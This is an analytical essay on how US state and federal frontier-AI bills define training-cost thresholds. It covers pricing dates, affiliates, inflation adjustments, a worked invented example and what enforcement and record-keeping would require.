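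An investor that supplies computing might count as a co-developer if it and the AI company are a "group of persons acting in concert". Print B does not define that phrase, which ordinarily means, in law, acting together toward a shared goal. Selling chip-hours to a developer is not enough, because that would make every cloud company a co-developer of its customers' models. The case is stronger if the cloud company helps decide what to train. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company and develop products jointly. Microsoft also built a supercomputer "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". The state could cite this as evidence, though collaborating on a supercomputer is different from jointly training a model.

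Casper and colleagues use a narrower test, which is whether the companies have a formal partnership. A contract is easier to prove than a shared purpose, but the companies could avoid the test by leaving that part of their agreement unwritten. Casper and colleagues also point out that detailed standards will have to deal with crowdsourced projects. If a thousand volunteers each lend some chips, they may well be acting in concert, but print B does not specify which of them must write the safety protocol.

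Under the FRONTIER Act, an investor's revenue and spending count toward the developer's totals only if the investor is an affiliate. Affiliate status depends on control, which the U.S. House text does not define. American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means.

A minority investor would rarely meet that test. According to NDTV Profit, Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor a board observer. According to the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects a majority of the directors.

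Amazon and Google each supply computing that Anthropic could not easily replace, which is the best argument for treating them as affiliates. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that relying on a few such companies could create conflicts of interest. But a strong bargaining position does not give a supplier control of its customer's business. A definition broad enough to cover minority investors would also produce odd results. Any startup that had trained a frontier model and sold Amazon a few percent of its shares would have to add Amazon's revenue and AI spending to its own. That would almost certainly put the startup in the top tier, whose duties the sponsors designed for companies spending at least $10 billion.

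Companies that exist only to finance chips are harder to classify. *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (Broadcom, 2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic. If the new company were Anthropic's affiliate, its purchases would count toward Anthropic's total as soon as it paid for them. Otherwise, only Anthropic's rent would count, over several years. Accounting rules classify such companies by who directs their most important activities and who bears their gains and losses. In this deal, lenders provide the money and Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value, which suggests that Anthropic is only a lessee and the new company is not its affiliate.

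For real affiliates, the FRONTIER Act could instead count the same computing twice. Suppose a parent buys $700 million of chips, and its subsidiary pays it $150 million a year to train on them. Over 36 months, the two companies together incur $1.15 billion, which is above the $1 billion condition, although only $700 million has left the group. When a parent and subsidiary publish combined accounts, they cancel payments between themselves. The Act adds up what affiliates spend "collectively" but has no such step, so the subsidiary would have to persuade the Commerce Department or a court to apply one.

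## Which date's prices apply

Chip rental prices can change by more than a third within a few months, so a market-price rule also needs a date. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. For 50 million chip-hours, that is $85 million at the October price and $117.5 million at the March price.

Suppose a developer uses 50 million chip-hours to train one model, paying $1.70 per chip-hour for the first half and $2.35 for the second. At 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the model meets any operations threshold and only its cost is in doubt. For every bill that uses market prices, the table substitutes the contract price so that only the pricing date differs.

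| Date rule | Where it appears | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | SB 1047's final text; RAISE | $85M |
| "At the time of training" | SB 1047 in June 2024 | Probably $101M |
| When the computing was used | Michigan HB 4668; $100M test in the Illinois amendments | $101M |
| None stated | Illinois HB 3506 as introduced | $85M to $117.5M |
| When the developer paid or came to owe the money | FRONTIER Act | Depends on its contracts |

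### How prices have moved

H100 prices fell for most of 2025. AWS cut its on-demand price by 44% in June, according to IntuitionLabs, and smaller cloud companies undercut one another through the summer. Most of the industry expected the decline to continue as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

Demand from AI agents and from image and video generation used nearly all the spare chips in January and February 2026. Memory prices also rose sharply, which led server makers to charge more and some cloud companies to delay new clusters. SemiAnalysis reports that the contract price passed $2 in late January and rose another 15 to 20% by mid-to-late February.

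| Date | One-year H100 contract | Cost of 50 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $95–105M |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $85M |
| Late January 2026 | About $2.00 | About $100M |
| Mid-to-late February 2026 | About $2.30–2.40 | $115–120M |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $117.5M |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $105–135M |
| October 2026 (estimate) | $2.76 | $138M |

The October 2026 figure adds AWS's 15% increase to the April contract price. Runpod's list price also rose, from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October, and Nebius's rose from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1.

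An average of published prices reacts slowly because providers seldom change their list prices. Azure has charged the same for its eight-chip machine since December 2023. Increases of about 20% at Runpod and Nebius added only 17 cents to the eight-seller mean of $7.36.

The date matters less under New York's RAISE Act, which requires published prices, because averages of those prices have stayed far above the $2.85 per chip-hour at which the 8-bit run reaches $100 million. The date could still change the result of the $5 million test for distilled models. At AWS's reservation price, used here in place of the average, a model that took 900,000 chip-hours to train would cost $4.7 million if training started in August 2026 and $5.4 million if it started in October.

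### Prices at the start of training

As amended on June 5, 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) (SB 1047) referred to market prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer at the time of training". The phrase "at the time of training" could specify which date's prices apply, or only when the developer had to assess them. The final text resolved the ambiguity by referring to prices "at the start of training".

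The change suited the bill, because a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down and have a written safety protocol before training began. The developer could not have known whether these duties applied if they depended on prices six months later. When prices are taken from the start of training, only the number of chip-hours remains uncertain, and the developer largely controls that. At $1.70 per chip-hour, for example, $100 million buys 58.8 million chip-hours, so a developer that plans to use 50 million can begin without a protocol and have room for delays.

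The developer still can't be completely certain, because a protocol takes time to write and it has to start before it knows the price on the first day of training. A developer planning in late January 2026 for a run of 50 million chip-hours would have expected a cost of about $100 million. If training began in late February, the cost was at least $115 million, and the developer would already have missed duties that applied before training. A developer whose estimate is this close to the threshold should prepare to comply.

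A start date matters less under RAISE, because its duties begin only before deployment, but the rule still simplifies the calculation by giving an auditor only one price to check.

The drawback is that a start-date rule understates what the computing was worth when prices rise during a run, as in the $85 million example, and overstates it when they fall. Suppose a developer uses 52 million chip-hours, and the price drops from $2.00 to $1.70 halfway through. The run costs $104 million at the starting price, but the hours were worth about $96 million when the developer used them.

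That second figure would have mattered for fines, because the California Legislature kept "at the time of training" in the final bill's penalty clause, where it probably refers to prices over the whole run. For the 52-million-hour model, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $9.6 million, slightly below the $10 million that the threshold seems to guarantee.

### Prices when the computing was used

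The Michigan Legislature's bill uses the prices at the time that "the computing power was used". The developer multiplies each month's chip-hours by that month's price and adds up the results. This follows the market more closely than using the prices on the start date, but the total remains uncertain until the run ends. Halfway through the run of 50 million chip-hours, the developer has used $42.5 million of computing and expects a total of $85 million. The price then rises, and the cost so far reaches $100 million with 1% of the run left.

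Finding out late that a model meets the cost threshold is less of a problem for a company under the Michigan bill than it would have been under California's. The Michigan bill applies to a company that "has developed" its models, and none of its requirements (a published protocol, regular reports and a yearly audit) has to be met before training.

The rule is ambiguous because the price at the time of use could mean either the price of a new contract signed that month or the average price customers were then paying, including under old contracts. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. The bill refers to "prevailing" prices, which could include the prices in those contracts. The developer should choose one meaning and keep to it, because switching from month to month would let it always pick the lower price.

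The Illinois General Assembly's first amendment to HB 3506 uses prices at the start of training for its $5 million test and prices at the time of use for its $100 million test. Suppose the developer divides its 50 million chip-hours equally among twenty foundation models, starts them all in October 2025 and finishes them in March 2026. Each model costs $4.25 million at the prices when training starts and $5.06 million at the prices when the developer uses the computing. The developer meets the $100 million test in both states but the $5 million test only in Michigan. The amendment gives no reason for using different dates.

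### No stated date

The original HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, gives no date for its prices. It refers to computing that "costs at least $100,000,000", and the present tense could be read, awkwardly, as applying today's prices to a model trained in the past. Under that reading, a developer that trained a model for $85 million in October 2025 would come under the act in March 2026 without doing any more training if prices had risen enough. If prices later fell, the act could stop applying to it.

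A court would probably reject that reading, because a company could not plan around it. The court would still have to choose between the start of training and the time of use. The committee handling the bill replaced this text when it adopted the first amendment by 7 votes to 4 on March 20, 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). The bill went back to the House Rules Committee that April.

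Illinois SB 3444 also does not specify which date's prices apply. Being covered is an advantage under that bill, so a developer would argue for the date with the highest prices.

One advantage of leaving the date unspecified is that a developer or court can use a more representative price if a run begins during a brief price spike. A drafter could get the same benefit with more certainty by specifying the average price over the three months before training.

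### Spending within a 36-month window

The federal FRONTIER Act counts actual spending, so it doesn't need a date for market prices. The spending test in the U.S. House of Representatives' text covers the preceding 36 months.

A price change affects this total slowly. Suppose a developer uses 15 million chip-hours a month at $1.70 each and has no other development spending. Its 36-month total is $918 million. If the price rises to $2.35 and stays there, the total passes $1 billion in the ninth month, even though the developer's usage hasn't changed. A second developer with a long contract at $1.70 would see no change in its total.

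The window suits a test of company size, because a short price spike has little effect and old spending eventually drops out. It would work badly for a single-model threshold, because the counted cost of a run near the threshold would fall each month once its payments began to leave the window.

### When does training start?

Neither SB 1047 nor RAISE defines the start of training. The most natural definition is the first update to the parameters that eventually become the released model. Small experiments, data filtering and cluster tests happen before that update, so they do not count as the start of training.

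If the developer uses 25 million chip-hours in October 2025, stops, and uses another 25 million in March 2026, the cost depends on what happens between the two periods.

If engineers pause a training run and later resume it from a saved checkpoint, they are still training the same model, so October prices apply to all 50 million chip-hours. The cost is $85 million.

A developer could exploit this reading by running 30,000 chips for a single day in October, saving the result and doing the rest of the training in March. The first day would cost $1.2 million and lower the calculated cost of the whole run from $117.5 million to $85 million. The developer would not have to predict prices, since it could make a token start every month and later resume the run it started when prices were lowest. Both bills require a reasonable assessment, which gives a court grounds to reject a token start. A clearer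 rule would set the start date as the day the run passed, say, 5% of its total chip-hours.

If the developer abandons the first attempt and begins again with new parameters, training starts in March. Under print B of RAISE, only the second 25 million chip-hours count, and they cost $59 million.

If the March hours are reinforcement learning, the decision on whether they count should also determine which date's prices apply. A developer that includes them in the final training run has one run with one start, so October prices apply. Print B's wording supports this, because it refers to the start of training "such model", and the model's training began in October. The same date applies when prices are falling, even though the developer would prefer to use the lower prices from the start of the later stage.

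**An old base.** The hardest case is a new model that continues a base the developer has already released. There are three possible results:

- $85 million, with October prices for everything, because the parameters descend from the October run.
- $117.5 million, with March prices for everything, because work on the new model began in March.
- $101 million, with each half at its own starting price.

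The third option is the most accurate, but both bills refer to a single start of training. The first option fits best if the base's chip-hours count toward the new model, since it would be odd to count computing from before training began. It fits less well when a developer keeps extending the same base for years, because computing done in 2028, for example, would still be valued at 2025 prices. If the base came from another company and its chip-hours do not count, training starts when the developer begins its own work.

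SB 1047 avoids the problem when the base model is a covered model. Further training then counts as fine-tuning, and its cost is calculated using prices "at the start of fine-tuning".

Under California's enacted law, SB 53, a developer qualifies once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, if it "intends to use" enough computing, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. The computing it plans to use therefore counts from the first day of training. SB 1047, by contrast, defined a covered model as one "trained using" a certain amount of computing, which literally describes a finished model, even though the bill imposed duties before training.

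### Chips that reach the market after the start

A long training run can move to a chip that nobody was renting out when training began. Under a start-date rule, there is no rental price to apply to that chip. A time-of-use rule avoids this problem because it applies the price at the time the chip is used.

Suppose a run starts on H100s in October 2025 and later uses 10 million hours on a new chip with the speed of NVIDIA's B200, which first rents for $3.68. The developer has two reasonable options:

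- Use the first rental price, which gives $36.8 million. This is a real price for the right chip, but from the wrong date.
- Convert the hours to H100 hours and use the October price. At equal utilization, the new chip does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so the 10 million hours become 22.7 million and cost $38.7 million.

The second option fits the bills better, because they use prices for cloud computing in general, as of the start of training. The results are close here only because the new chip's price is roughly proportional to its speed. If the new chip cost much less per operation, conversion would give the higher training cost.

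A third price, the contract price for the new chip, may also exist on the day training starts, because customers often reserve new chips before the cloud company has installed them. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that customers had already booked all capacity due by August or September. The contract price would usually be private, so it would be hard to use under RAISE.

### The inflation clause

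SB 1047 adjusts its $100 million threshold each year from January 1, 2026, using the change in California's consumer price index over the previous calendar year and rounding to the nearest $100. It does not adjust the price per chip-hour. If inflation were 3%, the threshold would rise to $103 million in the first year.

The inflation adjustment clause refers to "the dollar amount in this subdivision", which was clear in June 2024, when the subdivision contained only one dollar amount. The final version also contains the $10 million test for fine-tuned models. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, mentions the adjustment only for the $100 million figure. In California's codes, the singular generally includes the plural, so the adjustment probably applies to both amounts. It does not apply to the $10 million figure in the definition of derivative models, which is in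 a different subdivision.

The clause also does not specify which year's threshold applies to a run that crosses January 1. A run that began in December 2025 and cost $102 million would exceed the old threshold but not the new one. The threshold on the first day of training is the better choice because the price also comes from that day. Even under that rule, if a run began in early January, before the state could calculate the previous year's inflation, a developer within a few percent of the threshold would not know whether the run exceeded it.

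These adjustments are small compared with the changes in computing prices. The contract price of an H100 rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35 per hour. To cover the same number of chip-hours at the higher price, the threshold would have to rise from $100 million to $138 million. Tying the threshold to an index of computing prices could make that adjustment, but the cost test would then set a fixed quantity of computing, which the operations test already does.

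When the legislature added the clause, critics worried about falling prices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, expected the market cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million by the end of 2024, after which the law would cover less each year. At late-2024 contract prices, an 8-bit run of that size on H100s would have cost less than $100 million, but a 16-bit run would not.

Foley & Lardner likewise expected $100 million to buy more computing over time. It bought about 50 million H100 chip-hours in late 2024 and 59 million in October 2025, but only 43 million in March 2026. Newer chips fit the prediction better, since B200s did the same work for much less than H100s even during the 2026 shortage.

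Michigan's bill and the cost definitions in every version of HB 3506 have no inflation clause, unlike the Massachusetts copy of SB 1047. Their thresholds, like those in RAISE, therefore fall slowly in real terms, although a drop in computing prices could easily outweigh that effect.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the adjustment to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them alone. An increase cannot take effect until 180 days after the final regulation is published. If computing prices rose as fast as they did in early 2026, a developer could move into a higher tier and have to produce a safety framework within 90 days, well before a higher threshold could take effect.

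## One model calculated under each rule, and who judges the result

The same training project can cost $60 million under one rule and $166 million under another. The developer and model in this example are invented. The developer owns 24,000 H100s, at an assumed cost of $1 per chip-hour when their purchase price is spread over their useful life. The market prices come from one-year H100 contracts in October 2025 and March 2026.

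| Work | Dates | Chip-hours | Market price | Cost at market price | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | October 2025 to January 2026 | 40 million | $1.70 | $68M | $40M |
| Experiments | October 2025 to January 2026 | 30 million | $1.70 | $51M | $30M |
| Reinforcement learning | March and April 2026 | 20 million | $2.35 | $47M | $20M |

Pre-training performs about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The model therefore meets the operations test before reinforcement learning begins, and only its cost is in doubt.

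### The result under each rule

The table counts reinforcement learning in full and uses the contract prices for every market-price rule, including RAISE.

| Rule | Cost | Covers the model? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047; Massachusetts copy | $102M | Yes | Leaving out reinforcement learning ($68M) |
| RAISE, prints A and B | $102M | Yes | Leaving out reinforcement learning ($68M) |
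| SB 53, March 2025; HB 3506 as introduced | $102M to $141M, depending on the date | Yes | Leaving out reinforcement learning ($68M to $94M) |
| HB 3506 amendments; Michigan HB 4668 | $115M, or $166M with experiments | Yes | Leaving out reinforcement learning, but only if experiments don't count either |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Undefined | Yes, on operations alone | No choice about cost |
| FRONTIER Act, spending condition for the lower tier | $90M or about $1 billion | Probably, with enough revenue | Spreading the chip purchase over several years |
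| Actual spending on one model, with a $100M threshold (in no bill) | $60M | No | Using market prices ($102M) |
| Enacted California, New York and Illinois laws | Not needed | Yes, on operations alone | No choice about cost |

Under most of the state bills, the answer depends on whether reinforcement learning is counted, and counting only part of it isn't enough. If updating the parameters takes 30% of the reinforcement learning hours and writing and scoring answers takes the rest, a rule that counted only the updates would put the training cost at $78 million.

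If reinforcement learning counts, the pricing date doesn't change the answer, because the cost is $102 million at the starting price and $115 million at time-of-use prices. The date would change the maximum fine under SB 1047, whose penalty clause uses prices at the time of training. The limit for a first violation would be $11.5 million instead of $10.2 million.

The $102 million result is only 2% above the threshold, so small changes can put the model below it. The cost falls below $100 million if the average market price is $1.66 instead of $1.70, or if the engineers raise utilization in pre-training from 40% to 42%, which saves 1.9 million chip-hours. Under SB 1047, the inflation-adjusted threshold for 2026 could also put the model below the limit if California's prices had risen by more than 2% in 2025.

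The result under RAISE is more certain than the table suggests, because the act requires the calculation to use published prices. At any published average above $2.50, pre-training alone costs more than $100 million, so reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result. Published prices for reserved capacity averaged $5.67 in October 2026. They may have been lower when training began a year earlier, but the result would change only if they were less than half as high.

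In Michigan and under the Illinois amendments, the model's coverage also expires. If the computing must fall within the preceding 12 months, the total without experiments drops below $100 million in late October 2026, as the first month of pre-training leaves that period, and the total with experiments drops below it in early December. If only the model's completion must fall within the 12 months, coverage lasts until the end of April 2027.

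The FRONTIER Act produces the widest gap. The developer's 90 million chip-hours cost it $90 million, less than a tenth of the $1 billion condition. The bill disregards amortization, however, so it counts the full purchase price of the chips. At about $43,000 each, including servers and networking, 24,000 chips cost $1.03 billion. If the developer bought them within the past 36 months solely for AI development, the purchase alone meets the condition. If a tenth of their use goes to serving customers, the countable amount falls to $929 million, though salaries and other development spending would probably cover the difference. To reach the lower tier, the developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue. Even without that revenue, it is a frontier developer. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it therefore has to publish a report when it deploys the model and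 report critical safety incidents.

The enacted laws do not require this arithmetic. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, so passing 10^26 operations makes the invented model a frontier model in all three states.

### What "reasonably assessed" means

SB 1047 uses the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and RAISE assigns that assessment to "the person doing the training". No court has interpreted either phrase. SB 1047 never became law, and RAISE's definition was in effect for eight days at most.

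The word "reasonably" sets an objective standard, so an honest belief that the model cost $98 million isn't enough if no competent developer with the same records could have reached that figure. Federal merger rules set a more lenient standard. A company has to notify the government before a large acquisition, and where the threshold depends on fair market value, the buyer's board determines that value "in good faith", a phrase that SB 1047 and RAISE don't use.

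But the developer's assessment only has to be reasonable, so the state doesn't win just by producing a better estimate. If reasonable averages for October 2025 ranged from $1.60 to $1.80, the invented model would cost between $96 million and $108 million. The developer could defend any figure in that range, including one that leaves it outside the bill.

Environmental law is a close comparison, because factories also calculate for themselves whether they have passed a threshold. A facility that uses more than a set quantity of a listed toxic chemical must report on it every year. The forms are due by July 1 and cover the previous calendar year, according to the EPA. The statute lets the facility use data it already has or, where it has none, "reasonable estimates". The facility must keep the documents behind its threshold calculation and its estimates for three years. By the same logic, a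 developer could estimate the market price, which nobody can measure exactly, but would have to use the chip-hours its scheduling software has already recorded.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A cost assessment is partly an opinion of this kind. A developer that calculated five averages and kept only the lowest would be in a weak position, even if that average would have been acceptable had the developer calculated no others.

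Tax law shows why the timing of the paperwork matters. If the Internal Revenue Service corrects the prices that a multinational company charges between its subsidiaries, the company owes the additional tax and, if the correction is large enough, a penalty. The company can avoid the penalty, but not the tax, if it chose its pricing method reasonably, had the documentation when it filed its return, and provides it within 30 days of a request. SB 1047 and RAISE are more generous, since they don't cover a developer that reasonably assesses its training cost as below the threshold.

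A developer that never made an assessment has nothing for a court to review, but it shouldn't benefit from that. In *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930), George M. Cohan had kept no proper records of his business expenses. A federal appeals court required the tax board to estimate them but allowed it to resolve doubts against Cohan because the missing records were his own fault. A court could treat a developer without a cost calculation the same way.

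### What a state lawyer would have to show

In a civil suit, the state normally has to prove every element of its claim. To enforce SB 1047 or RAISE, the attorney general would have to prove that the model met the cost test, and the difficulty would depend on which step of the calculation the two sides disputed.

| The developer's step | Its figure | Kind of dispute | What the state has to show |
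|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out reinforcement learning | $68M | Legal | The bill's wording includes it |
| Uses its own cost of $1 per chip-hour | $60M | Legal | The bill requires market prices |
| Leaves out 2 million hours of restarts and waiting | $99M | Mostly factual | The logs assign those hours to the run |
| Uses a market price of $1.65 | $99M | Estimate | No reasonable assessment would have produced that price |

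The developer has real latitude only in the last row. The first two disputes are about what the statute means, which a court would decide for itself even though the bill lets the developer assess the cost. The latitude doesn't extend to the operations test either. In AGORA's text of SB 1047, the clause on fine-tuned models puts "as reasonably assessed by the developer" directly after "the cost of which", and no similar words accompany the number of operations.

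This favors the state in the case of the invented model, because the developer's most valuable argument, that reinforcement learning doesn't count, is a legal one. SB 1047 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state where the wording is ambiguous. RAISE has no such instruction. A developer facing a $10 million fine could still object that the law gave it no fair warning, especially if the state's reading was new.

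Contesting the $1.65 would take much more work. The state could win if the developer:

- used prices from the wrong month
- relied on offers that nobody could have used for thousands of chips
- averaged only the sellers that suited it
- gave investors or lenders a higher estimate of the market price for the same period.

The state would then have to show that a proper assessment puts the cost above $100 million. If the developer carelessly used August prices but a careful assessment for October could have reached $1.64, the mistake makes no difference.

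Such a case may be harder to find than to win. SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to hire an auditor every year and file a compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. A developer that put its cost at $98 million would not have had to do either, so no outsider would have checked the calculation. Print B of RAISE gives the attorney general access to a large developer's safety protocol, but does not require anyone to provide a cost figure.

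The attorney general could also request the customer records that SB 1047 required from companies operating large computing clusters. Those records might identify some developers that rent computing power, but not the invented developer, which supplies its own. Employees might also report a suspected violation. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee note that existing law already protects employees who report information to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation. An engineer could therefore report a suspicious cost calculation without first proving that the model exceeded the threshold.

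### Bills that name no assessor

Michigan's HB 4668, every version of Illinois HB 3506 and the March 2025 version of SB 53 don't specify who assesses the cost. The developer has to calculate it to know whether it must comply, but a court wouldn't have to defer to the developer's figure. Each side would bring an expert on the price of computing power, and the judge or jury would decide which figure was more likely to be right.

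The Michigan bill is riskier for a developer near the threshold. Suppose a developer carefully calculates a cost of $98 million and a court later finds that it was $101 million. Under SB 1047 or RAISE, the developer's figure would probably stand. Under the Michigan bill, the developer would have broken the law for as long as it had no published protocol. Its good faith could at most reduce the fine, since the bill lets a court consider the severity of the violation and whether it led, or could have led, to a critical risk. An honest error of 3% is hardly severe.

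Before suing over retaliation against a whistleblower, the Illinois attorney general may require a large developer to file a written statement under oath. The Illinois amendments don't provide the same power in their section on safety protocols, where it would be useful in a dispute over training cost.

Under SB 3444, the developer would probably have to prove that its model is a frontier model, since a defendant claiming protection from liability usually has to show that it qualifies. The hypothetical developer could rely on the number of operations used to train its model, without mentioning cost. A developer whose model used fewer than 10^26 operations would have to prove a cost above $100 million, and would have a much stronger incentive to keep good records than under any of the other bills.

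The FRONTIER Act also doesn't appoint anyone to assess whether a developer meets the spending test. Its exception for good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances" applies only to the report on a newly deployed model, so it doesn't excuse a mistaken spending calculation. Suppose a developer with enough revenue puts its 36-month total at $950 million, when the correct figure is $1.02 billion. Once its compliance deadline passes, each day without a safety framework is a separate violation with a fine of up to $1 million, so a month's delay could cost $30 million.

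Large frontier developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department. Their disclosure statements would cover the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but not its spending, so the department would receive no spending figure to check, even from developers that agree they are in the tier.

The federal bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. State attorneys general could instead opt in to receive incident reports and sue under the federal act. Before suing, they would usually have to notify the U.S. Attorney General, who could intervene.

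### Records that support the figure

The itemized report that Casper and colleagues propose would have to be auditable and justify every exclusion and estimate. They would accept an estimate when, for example, a developer queries another company's closed model and can't see how much computing each answer took. None of the bills requires such a report, but it would be the best evidence a developer could have that its assessment was reasonable.

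For the invented model under SB 1047, the core of the report could fit in one table.

| Item | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.70 | Counted? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40 million | $68.0M | Yes | Scheduler logs and checkpoint history |
| Reinforcement learning: updating parameters | 6 million | $10.2M | Yes | Scheduler logs, by type of job |
| Reinforcement learning: writing and scoring answers | 14 million | $23.8M | Yes | Scheduler logs, by type of job |
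| Experiments | 30 million | $51.0M | No | List of jobs and the reason for excluding them |
| Total counted | 60 million | $102.0M | | |

Listing the excluded work is as important as listing the included work. A state lawyer who believes that experiments count can add their $51 million without asking for more data, and the two sides can then concentrate on the law. If the developer had reported only a total, the lawyer would first have to find out what it included.

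The developer should keep a separate file on the price. Cloud companies overwrite their price pages, so the file should include dated copies saved at the start of training, along with any quotes the developer received and any index values as first published. A short memo should explain which sellers and terms the average includes and report any other averages the developer calculated. The memo will be far stronger evidence if someone signs and dates it in October 2025 than if a lawyer writes it after the state has opened an investigation.

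Under an actual-spending rule, the developer instead needs purchase invoices, payment dates, electricity bills, leases and payroll records, along with the method it used to divide the cost of shared chips between development and customer service. A company that might come under both a state bill and the FRONTIER Act would need both sets of documents, because its spending can't be calculated from chip-hours.

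Exclusions need particular care when the cost is close to the threshold. To use Casper and colleagues' exception for safety work, a developer would have to document why the work didn't also make the model more capable. If the invented developer could classify just 1.2 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning as safety work, its cost would fall to slightly below $100 million. None of the state bills allows this exemption, so under SB 1047 those hours should stay in the total. If a legislature did adopt it, the classification of this work could decide whether the cost exceeds $100 million.

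Casper and colleagues also suggest that regulators publish guidance on estimation methods, documentation templates and tolerable margins of error. With a margin of 5%, the invented model's cost could be from $97 million to $107 million, so the guidance would have to specify whether a developer in that position must comply.

RAISE requires a large developer to keep its safety protocol for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but it has no such requirement for cost records. A developer just below the threshold should still keep its cost records for that long, since they may be its only evidence that it was below the threshold.

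### Estimates made before training

A developer can assemble all of these records only after training, but Print A of RAISE required some companies to know earlier whether a model would make them large developers. The requirement covered anyone who was not yet a large developer but set out to train a frontier model that would make them one "if completed as planned." Before training, they had to write a safety and security protocol and send a redacted copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

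The New York State Senate's text left the two parts on testing procedures out of this early protocol, but kept the cybersecurity protections, the description of how the developer would meet its obligations and the names of the responsible senior staff. The newcomer didn't have to publish the protocol until it was ready to deploy the model.

The invented developer would have had to make its estimate by October 2025. Its plan for 60 million chip-hours at $1.70 comes to $102 million, so the duty applies. If it had planned only 15 million hours of reinforcement learning, the estimate would have been $93.5 million and the duty would not have applied. If it had then extended reinforcement learning to 20 million hours because the model was still improving, it would have become a large developer at the end of training, with duties before deployment. The words "as planned" mean it still would not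 have broken the earlier rule in hindsight.

SB 1047 also imposes duties before training, but it has no equivalent wording. Under a strict reading, a developer that reasonably planned for a cost of $93.5 million and ended at $102 million violated the bill on the first day of training. However, the bill refers to a reasonable assessment, and at that point a developer can only forecast the cost, so a court would probably accept a careful forecast.

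A dispute over such a plan might go the way a federal securities rule on company forecasts suggests. Under that rule, a forecast is fraudulent only if someone shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or not in good faith. The state's best evidence would be the developer's other plans from the same month. If the board had approved a budget for 60 million chip-hours while the developer's lawyers worked from 55 million, the lower figure would have no reasonable basis.

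Print B dropped the rule for newcomers, and the New York State Senate's revised text contains no duty that depends on a forecast. That makes the cost test easier to apply, but a first-time developer could spend months training a frontier model without a protocol to protect it from theft. The cybersecurity part of print A's reduced protocol would have covered that period.

The enacted laws make forecasting necessary again, but of operations rather than cost, because SB 53 applies once a developer has begun training, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. Operations are easier to forecast. Once the invented developer has chosen the number of parameters and training tokens, it knows that pre-training will take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the cost also depends on how well the chips perform. If utilization were 35% instead of 40%, pre-training would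 take 45.7 million chip-hours, and the cost of the full run would rise from $102 million to $112 million with no change in the number of operations.
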